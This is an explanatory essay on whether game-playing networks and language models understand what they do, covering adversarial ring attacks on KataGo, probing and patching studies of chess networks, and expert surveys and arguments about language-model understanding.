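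In *Game analysis*, Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert player, goes through a game in which KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189. He thinks a player with a few months' experience might have saved it. In another game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91 per cent on move 248 and below 1 per cent on its next turn. The estimate rose back above 99 per cent, then fell and rose again before the attacker captured the ring on move 273.

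Pelrine learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the KGS server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

A group's safety depends on its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. Wu has suggested that information about liberties spreads through the network from stone to neighbouring stone, and that in a ring it may go round repeatedly without the network detecting the repetition. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. The games alone can't confirm this hypothesis.

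#### Three attempts at a defence

Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues gave it more training against the new version, it won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions, and they put another copy through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. They also built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that handles the board differently, in case KataGo's design was to blame. New ring attacks beat all of them:

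| Program under attack | Defence | Simulations a move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | One year of training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of the same training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Copy of KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

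Attacks generally won less often against the retrained programs. Running more simulations also helped the nine-round copy, cutting one attack's win rate from 81 per cent at 512 simulations to 4 per cent at 4,096. But each defence worked much better against the attacks it was trained on than against new ones. One new attack, which didn't use a ring, got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations.

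### Missing understanding or a blind spot?

Tseng and colleagues infer from lost games that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". If they are right, the programs lack mechanistic understanding of ring-shaped groups. But a network that represented the ring and failed to use that information would lose in the same way.

The failure may instead be a blind spot of the kind any skilled player has. For a long time, human players dismissed fifth-line shoulder hits because of a rule of thumb that worked in most games but failed in some. Rings are very rare in normal play, so a program that trains on its own games gets little practice with them. A good player can have a gap like this and still understand the rest of the game.

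One way to tell these apart is to see how a system behaves after a correction. A system that represents the general fact should need only one, as with the closing of Aunt Bertha's museum. A person who has once lost a ring of stones can recognise the next one even if it is bigger or in another corner. The retrained programs coped with the rings they had practised on but lost to variants that people find no harder. This suggests that training had corrected their judgement of particular shapes without teaching them a general rule about rings.

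Other known weaknesses fit this explanation. A ladder, often the first tactic beginners learn, is a chase across the board in which each side has only one sensible move at every step. Go networks have trouble judging how ladders will end, so Wu gave KataGo a separate hand-written routine for reading them. Wang and colleagues also constructed a position that Black can always win by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the time. In both cases, a person can state a procedure and repeat it as long as necessary. The networks seem to rely instead on judgements that work for most positions but fail when the same step has to be repeated many times.

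More search partly makes up for this. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had chosen the losing move after 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move after 500,000. The program applies the capture rule correctly, so it detects the danger once its search reaches the capture. But in five harder positions it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that avoids the word "understanding". They call a system human-robust if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person, taking over without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. None of the programs they tested meets this standard, because an amateur could defeat the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the bait first.

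The comparison with people is not quite fair, though. The attackers trained on huge numbers of games against an opponent that never changed or learned from a defeat. No one can train that way against Lee Sedol, who would remember earlier games and adapt, so people may have equally absurd weaknesses that no one has been able to discover. But the programs' failure to generalise from one ring to another does not depend on this comparison.

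The most reasonable conclusion is that these programs don't understand certain specific facts, including the safety of ring-shaped groups, and that this is little evidence about their grasp of the rest of the game. The evidence from KataGo and its relatives may not apply in every detail to the AlphaGo of 2016. However, Wang and colleagues report that another team used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and won 65 per cent of games when the replica ran 800 simulations a move.

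The weakness went unnoticed for a long time, and this is the most important fact for assessing professionals' impressions. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their attack. Professionals formed their view of these programs from ordinary games, in which rings almost never appear. A program that judged rings correctly would have impressed them no more than one that didn't, so their admiration was almost no evidence of whether a program could do so (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

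### Ten years later

In his article for the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis called move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box. But he wrote that a truly creative system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, as well as new strategies for playing it. This is a higher standard than Lee's in 2016, but it also concerns what a system produces, so meeting it would not show how the system worked.

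In July 2026 Lee, who now teaches at the Korean university UNIST, said that AI had widened the gap between the top Go professionals and the rest because the best players make better use of it (서울신문, 2026, *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해*). He described AI as overwhelming within limited domains and said it was up to people to set the direction and the philosophy. In September he added that Go had shown how quickly people improve when they study AI and come to understand it (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). Lee is a good witness to this because he can compare how professionals played before and after they had such programs to learn from.

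Also in July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*. The best human still needed a substantial head start against KataGo in ordinary positions, even though an amateur with the right trick had beaten it after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

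According to 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), professionals tend to avoid fighting KataGo because, when it starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, they are almost certain that it has a follow-up ready. This is sensible in most positions, but KataGo also leaves its rings undefended, and there it has no follow-up.

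## What inspection found inside game-playing networks

Kasparov credited Deep Blue with a human sense of danger, and Hassabis credited AlphaGo with foresight. Fan Hui said that AlphaGo's most famous move was not a human move. If descriptions like these are true of a network, its internal activity should contain something corresponding to concepts that human players use, future moves, or ideas that people don't have. Since 2021, several teams have looked for all three. They have worked mostly on chess, partly because conventional chess programs contain exact definitions of many concepts that players use.

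### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any human concepts in its network must have developed during training. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for such concepts. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. For example, one rule gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Another scores how safe the king is. The team took that score from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with separate rules for king safety, threats, mobility and so on. They added 116 rules of their own for features such as pins and forks.

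For each concept, the team ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and saved the activity values after each of its twenty blocks of layers. They then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of those values, to estimate the concept's value, with a penalty for using too many of them. They tested each probe on positions not used in fitting. They repeated this on copies of the network saved during a training run of a million steps to chart when each concept became readable and in which block.

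They also trained probes on the raw board and on the untrained network. If a probe on the trained network beats both, the network's computation must have made the information easier to read.

Probes detected many concepts poorly until about 32,000 steps, 3 per cent of the way through training. After that, their accuracy rose steeply over the network's first ten blocks and then levelled off. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe on the tenth block accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy kept rising through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead.

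The team also tried to use the human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who was winning. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the best weights settled near the values beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. Material dominated early in training, and king safety, mobility and threats became important only at around 32,000 steps.

A chess teacher would therefore recognise much of what the network's activity contains. But the probes measure correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, and a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept. This is hard to rule out by changing the position. Suppose an enemy rook is attacking a queen that shields its king. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so the researcher would change two things at once. Changing the network's activity directly avoids this problem,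 but may produce a state that no real position would.

Low scores are also ambiguous. Several concepts involving pawns were hard to read, but this may be because pawns are spread across the board and the method penalized using many numbers. Information about threats was easier to read in the early blocks than in the late ones. The network may have discarded it after using it, or kept it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

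In the published version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) conclude that their concepts describe only the earlier layers of AlphaZero. When they had an algorithm find recurring patterns of activity without telling it what to look for, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Anything in AlphaZero that human players have no word for could be in those later layers, but an unexplained pattern isn't necessarily a new idea about chess.

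### Kramnik's reading of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the study's authors, gave his impressions before he saw the other results. He read games between versions of AlphaZero saved at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps, a hundred for each pair of neighbouring versions. He thought the earliest version had a crude grasp of what pieces were worth and the next had a solid one. In his view, the later versions differed mainly in how they handled king safety and how well they judged which attacks would succeed.

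The analysis of the network's estimates gave the same order, with material first and king safety later. This counts in favour of expert impressions. Kramnik was well placed to form them, because a player who misjudges material loses pieces, and a champion can see that on the board. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Human beginners also learn about material first, so a coach who assumed that AlphaZero learned like a pupil would have guessed the same order.

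Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill, the ability to find short forcing sequences, before positional skill. To test this, the team had the versions play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123.

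McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence for Kramnik's remark, but it may be weaker than that. If positional skill came later, it should have started to catch up in the second period, but the tactical gains were larger in both. The quiet openings also produced more draws, which tends to shrink the measured gap between a stronger and a weaker player.

Judging a machine from one version of it can be misleading. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can reply on the third move by bringing out a knight (the Berlin defence) or by pushing an edge pawn. The team trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high. Many players today consider the moves equally good. Someone who had seen only one of these networks might have thought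 it had discovered the better move, when its preference was an accident of training.

### Go players' own vocabulary

Many Go concepts are too vague to write down as rules, so in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used people's comments on real games instead. They collected about 10,000 games in which volunteer reviewers had commented on the moves, and trained probes to predict from a network's activity whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term.

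They tested a network that had learned to imitate human games and played at the level of a good amateur, and ELF OpenGo, a much stronger self-taught network similar to AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero. Each score below is the probability that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word higher than a random one whose comment doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | Self-taught network |
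|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall (a row of stones) | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Cut (a move that separates two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| "Opponents" (an ordinary word, for comparison) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Go terms were generally easier to predict than ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. They were easiest to predict from the later layers, while patterns that a simple rule can detect were easiest to predict from the early ones. Some of the scores were low mainly because reviewers often don't mention what both players can see.

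The last row shows the usual weakness of probes. Neither network needs the word "opponents", yet the probes predicted it better than "wall". The word presumably tends to appear in comments on certain kinds of position, which the probes can recognise. Some of the scores for Go terms may have the same explanation, and Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that the networks use the concepts.

The two networks also had very similar scores, although the self-taught one was far stronger, so these terms hardly capture what made it stronger. Neither network is the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. The study shows that two quite different Go networks carry information related to human Go terms, which supports only the modest conclusion that AlphaGo's networks probably did too.

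### A patching experiment step by step

Foresight is easier to test in a network that plays without search, because any look-ahead must then happen inside the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. They switched off its search and used only the policy network, which chooses a move in one pass through fifteen layers. A similar network playing this way has reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs' ratings. It might play this well using only heuristics, such as favouring knight moves that attack two pieces at once.

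Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change its activity one square at a time. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, which makes the rook move the third. They wanted to know whether the network represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move. The experiment goes like this:

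1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the knight move.
2. Make a copy of the board with one small change, in this case on h6, after which the knight move is no longer good.
3. Run the network on the changed board and save its activity.
4. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the numbers for one square with the saved ones. Let the remaining layers finish as usual.
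5. Record how far the probability of the knight move falls. Repeat step 4 with another square or another layer.

In the early layers, replacing the numbers for h6 did the most damage, as expected, because the two boards differ on that square. In the late layers, the most important square was g6, which the network uses to calculate its score for the knight move. But in the middle layers, the most important square was h4, which the rook would not reach until White's next turn.

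The same thing happened across 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of patching in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. At the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, which excluded the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37.

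The team's other experiments make it less likely that h4 matters for a simpler reason, such as a rule of thumb about rooks that can reach the same file as the enemy king. The team looked at attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one square to another. One head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square, which the network would need if it were evaluating the first move by its consequences. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's 4,095 other connections together had a much smaller effect.

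Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. A "rook head", for example, connects squares a rook could travel between. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the team blocked the information leaving the third move's square, but only in the heads for the piece due to land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. There is no obvious reason for a heuristic about the current position to include what a rook could do from a square it hasn't reached.

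Finally, the team trained a probe to predict the square where the third move would land, given the first move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. The probe alone might have found information that the network never uses, and patching alone shows that a square matters but not what the network stores there.

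### How the team chose its puzzles

The 22,500 puzzles were heavily filtered, so they don't represent ordinary chess. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10 per cent probability to one of the winning side's moves, since heuristics might be enough to solve it. They also removed puzzles that Leela failed and those in which the opponent's reply wasn't fairly obvious. This left 2.5 per cent of the original set.

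This was a sensible way to test for look-ahead, but the study can't show how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game. The probe's 92 per cent accuracy also applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the reply is nearly forced. Nobody could expect a probe to do as well in a position with four reasonable replies.

In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The figure was 47 per cent before the selection, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. So the best evidence for look-ahead comes from short tactical combinations. The moves that most impressed Kasparov and Lee were quiet ones whose benefits came many moves later, and these experiments provide little evidence about how a network finds such moves.

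The results also depend on how the boards were changed. For each puzzle, the team generated a few hundred small changes and chose one that ruined the best move for Leela but hardly affected the smaller network's output. With a cruder change, such as an enemy pawn attacking g6, patching would have highlighted simpler parts of the network. Patching also showed no special role for the square of the opponent's reply. This could mean that Leela ignores the reply, or only that the reply was too obvious for the comparison to reveal anything.

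### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined some of these questions in the same network. Using probes, he could decode the opponent's replies from the network's activity, even though patching again showed no direct effect. He could also decode the player's later moves, but less accurately for moves further ahead. Accuracy for the seventh move was low but still better than on a random network.

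Cruz tested whether Leela compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. He found 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela chose each about half the time. When he patched the square of the third move in one line, the probability of the first move in the other line often rose. One would expect this if the network weighs the two lines against each other.

The mechanism varies a good deal between types of position. The head that carried information back to the first move mattered most when the line ended in checkmate. A different head played a similar role in some longer lines that did not end in checkmate. In puzzles where the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

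Cruz says he cannot determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The answer depends partly on what counts as planning. Leela makes a single pass through fifteen layers, so it can't explore a large tree of moves as Deep Blue did. But if look-ahead means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one, Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, even if it does so with a collection of specialised patterns.

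### Mates that the network found and did not play

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela failed, so their study couldn't show what happens when it goes wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that when Leela's network misses a mate in two, it has often seen the mate, although a grandmaster watching would naturally say that it hadn't.

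Researchers passed the activity at each layer straight to the output stage to find out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the full network played a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

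Two results suggest that the intermediate layers did not find the right moves by luck alone, even though they play badly and at some stages favour checks and captures, which most of the winning moves were. In 63 per cent of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, almost at the end of the network. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the patching, the blocking of connections and the probes, and found the same signs of look-ahead as in the puzzles that Leela solves, though with somewhat smaller effects.

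Researchers trace the network's failures on puzzles to a preference for safe play that grows stronger in the late layers. When they pushed the network's activity away from concepts such as king safety, it solved 72 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. The preference probably helps in most games, where sacrificing a piece is usually a mistake.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a newer Leela network. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move 29 per cent and preferred a different capture at 36 per cent. The team broke the network's activity down into thousands of simpler features and traced which ones affected each move. The network had detected the bishop that supports the queen, but it gave too much weight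 to defensive considerations around one of White's own pawns. This is a single position, and the team presents its explanation as a possible one.

For this study, three chess players looked at the positions in which a feature was active and rated how consistent they were. The two kinds of extracted feature averaged 4.2 and 3.7 out of 5, while the network's individual neurons averaged 2.1. For a selection of features, the team then wrote the suspected meaning as an exact rule and checked it by computer. One feature, for example, was active only on squares that the player's own knight could reach. A player's sense of what a group of positions has in common can be very useful once researchers have used the network's internal activity to select the positions.

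Details found in one network may not hold for another, or even for the same network at a different setting. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. As the rating setting goes up, the attention heads that matter most for knight forks lie deeper in the network.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

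All these studies looked for things that chess players already have words for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas that players lack. They started from AlphaZero's search, which considers many lines and picks one. For each position they recorded the network's activity along the chosen line (z⁺) and along a line that the search had rated lower (z⁻). They then looked for a set of weights v, most of them zero, for which

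v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the two lines.

The weighted sum v · z measures something that the chosen line has more of, such as space or active pieces. The team treated each set of weights as a candidate concept and, for each, collected other positions where the same inequality held.

Most candidate concepts were useless, so the team filtered them in two ways. First, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on some of a concept's positions and checked whether it improved on the others, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Then they tested whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than from its activity on grandmasters' games. If they couldn't, they discarded the concept as already present in human play.

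Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the last stage. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
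| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then moves it back to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. Several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which would lose if the pawn had not moved.

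The improvement is encouraging, but only four players took part, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. They did run a comparison with weaker versions of AlphaZero, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

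The first column of results best shows how well experts can read a machine unaided. The best players in the world, with time to think, found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of these positions. The figure would be much higher in ordinary positions, because the team had picked ones that were hard even for AlphaZero, where two versions of the program disagreed. Still, the champions usually couldn't predict AlphaZero's move in the positions where it was most likely to be doing something unfamiliar.

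Finding the move is also easier than explaining the idea behind it. After seeing the solutions, the grandmasters called them "clever" and "not natural", much as Go professionals had described move 37. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They cite move 37 as a leading example of knowledge that only a machine had, but their method has been applied to AlphaZero's chess network, not to AlphaGo.

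The description "not natural" is consistent with the team's second filter, which kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. But the study doesn't report also showing the grandmasters puzzles from the concepts this filter rejected. They might have found those equally unnatural, because a difficult move can look strange even when it rests on a familiar idea.

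## What experts say about language models, and on what grounds

Chess and Go players judged programs that could do only one thing. Language models write, translate, program and prove theorems, so linguists, philosophers, psychologists and mathematicians can all claim some expertise in judging them, and they disagree. Some go by the answers they have read. Others argue from how the models learn, and the strength of their arguments doesn't depend on whether they have read any answers.

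### How researchers divide

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022 that asked researchers who study how computers process language whether they agreed with a list of statements. The results cover 327 people who had written at least two recent papers in the field. Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed that "some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ...".

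The respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important language problem | 17% | 47% |

The experts knew that their field was split on whether language models understand, but they greatly overestimated how much their colleagues believed in scaling. The few who were completely confident in their guesses were off by 21 points on average, slightly more than those who were less confident.

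The 51 per cent figure is weak evidence about the models of 2022, because the statement was about what some model could do with enough data. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever meaning they thought the field should adopt, so two researchers could expect the same behaviour from a model and still give opposite answers. Agreement rose to 67 per cent for a model that could also learn from images and other data. For the text-only model, it was 61 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Europe, although researchers in both places could read the same papers and test the same models.

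*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers from language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 per cent agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. When respondents picked the intelligent entities from a list, these systems ranked between ants and amoebas. But only 36 per cent said the systems lacked language understanding, which Højer and colleagues take as a sign that opinion has shifted since 2022.

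That comparison is shaky. The 2022 survey let respondents say that they knew too little to answer or that a question was ill-posed, and its percentages exclude those who did. The later survey asked respondents to tick whatever they thought language models lacked, so someone who left a box blank may have had no opinion. For instance, 47 per cent didn't tick embodiment, or being situated in a physical environment, though a chatbot plainly lacks it.

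About 56 per cent of students called the systems intelligent, while 77 per cent of senior researchers said they weren't. The senior researchers may have said this because they know more, or because they built their careers on other methods. Respondents whose goal was to create intelligent technology were also more likely to call the systems intelligent. They may have chosen that goal because they already believed it was within reach, or come to believe this because they had chosen it.

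The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence instead surveyed people about AI's prospects. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up existing systems was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. All three surveys predate the models of 2026.

More evidence about the models may not end the disagreement. Millière (2026) traces it to much older disputes about the nature of language and cognition, and *Charting the landscape of machine understanding* observes that AI researchers have not agreed on what machine understanding is.

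### The argument from impressive answers

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version of GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top. A person who gave this answer would understand something about weight and eggshells. Bubeck and colleagues took many such answers as signs of a general intelligence, but conceded that their approach was subjective and informal. Mitchell and Krakauer quote another researcher, who concluded from conversations with Google's LaMDA that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts".

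This argument also assumes that a system without understanding would seldom give such answers. Sceptics reply that people have no intuition for what statistical correlations can produce at this scale, so the experts don't know how often such a system would give these answers, which is the second percentage in their likelihood ratio. Sceptics also point to the Eliza effect, people's readiness to credit a machine with understanding on slight evidence. Both objections apply directly because the argument rests on impressions.

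Readers can follow the steps in a model's written reasoning, but they often misjudge how those steps depend on one another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports an experiment in which 80 people read such texts and tried to identify which steps causally depended on which. They were right 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25. Nobody reached 50 per cent, and experience made no significant difference. Even when large majorities chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time.

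In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and her colleagues asked models to work out how one coloured grid turns into another and to state the rule that explained their answer. When the grids were given as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but the best models' rules often relied on superficial features and captured the intended idea much less often than people's rules did. When the grids were given as images, accuracy fell sharply, although many of the stated rules were right. Someone who looked only at the answers would therefore have overrated the models on text and perhaps underrated them on images. However, the stated rules are also output, so they may not be the rules the models followed.

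Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a more systematic way to learn from outputs. They infer a number from a model's answers, interpret it as the model's degree of belief in something, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. If a model seems 80 per cent sure that it will rain, for example, it should advise taking an umbrella, accept certain bets and refuse others. Smolin and Wilder found that highly capable models fit this description well, and that the fit generally improves with capability. One would expect such consistency from a system that represents the relevant fact and uses it for many purposes. This is still indirect evidence of what happens inside the model, but anyone can repeat the test, and the result does not depend on anyone's impression of the model.

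### The argument from the task of prediction

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, calls it crazy to think that a system can't be intelligent because it only predicts the next word. He told the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2023 that predicting the next word really accurately requires understanding the sentence. The same year, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel. On the last page the detective gathers everyone together and announces the name of the murderer, and predicting that name requires following the plot. The argument runs as follows:

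1. Some words in a text depend on facts that the text has not stated.
2. A system can predict those words reliably only if it represents the facts.
3. Language models predict such words reliably.
4. So language models represent the facts.

This argument rests on how well models predict text, which researchers can measure, and on a premise about what prediction requires, so it does not depend on anyone's impressions. In principle, a table of stored texts could predict well without representing any facts, just as Block's machine could hold a conversation by looking up stored replies. But no real model could hold a large enough table. A model has to compress what it reads, and representing the facts behind a text is often an efficient way to do that.

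A model can predict text very well on average without being able to identify the murderer in a detective novel. Training scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose a novel has 100,000 words and five suspects, and a model gives each suspect a probability of 20 per cent. On the murderer's name, it loses log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, compared with a model that is certain of the right answer. Averaged over the whole book, this is 0.000023 bits a word, so small improvements in predicting commas would improve its score more.

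Defenders can reply that a model uses up the easy improvements first, so further progress has to come from harder ones. The skills needed to identify the murderer, such as keeping track of who knew what and when, also help with thousands of other words in the book. This makes it more plausible that very good predictors represent many facts, but it doesn't establish that they represent any particular one.

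Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, has tested the second premise. According to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), he judges understanding by whether a model has a stable but flexible picture of the world that lets it reason in unfamiliar conditions. In a 2024 study, he and his colleagues trained a network on routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. It gave valid directions almost every time. But when the team reconstructed the map implied by its routes, they found streets that don't exist, some crossing over others. When they closed 1 per cent of the streets, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

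That network was much smaller than a chatbot and learned only one task, so a large language model might do better. But its results show that a system can predict almost perfectly under normal conditions without accurately representing what produced its data. The argument from prediction is strongest when the test includes conditions absent from training, because familiarity with the usual routes no longer helps.

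Hinton supports the argument with impressions from particular exchanges. For example, he told GPT-4 that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade. In talks in 2025, he also described how he thinks the models work, comparing words to Lego bricks with thousands of dimensions that change shape until they fit the bricks around them. He said that people understand language in much the same way. This is a hypothesis about mechanism from someone who helped to invent the technology. It is also a claim about the brain, which inspecting a language model alone can't confirm.

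### The argument from training on form

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, however well it predicts. They illustrate this with two people, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at detecting patterns, and by listening it eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

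For a while A notices nothing. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies with praise, because B used to praise inventions. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. In an appendix, Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and one of its replies was "You're not going to get away with this!"

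The story illustrates an argument about form and meaning. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate, which usually involves things outside language. According to the argument, a system trained only on text cannot learn what the forms are used to communicate, because text contains only the forms.

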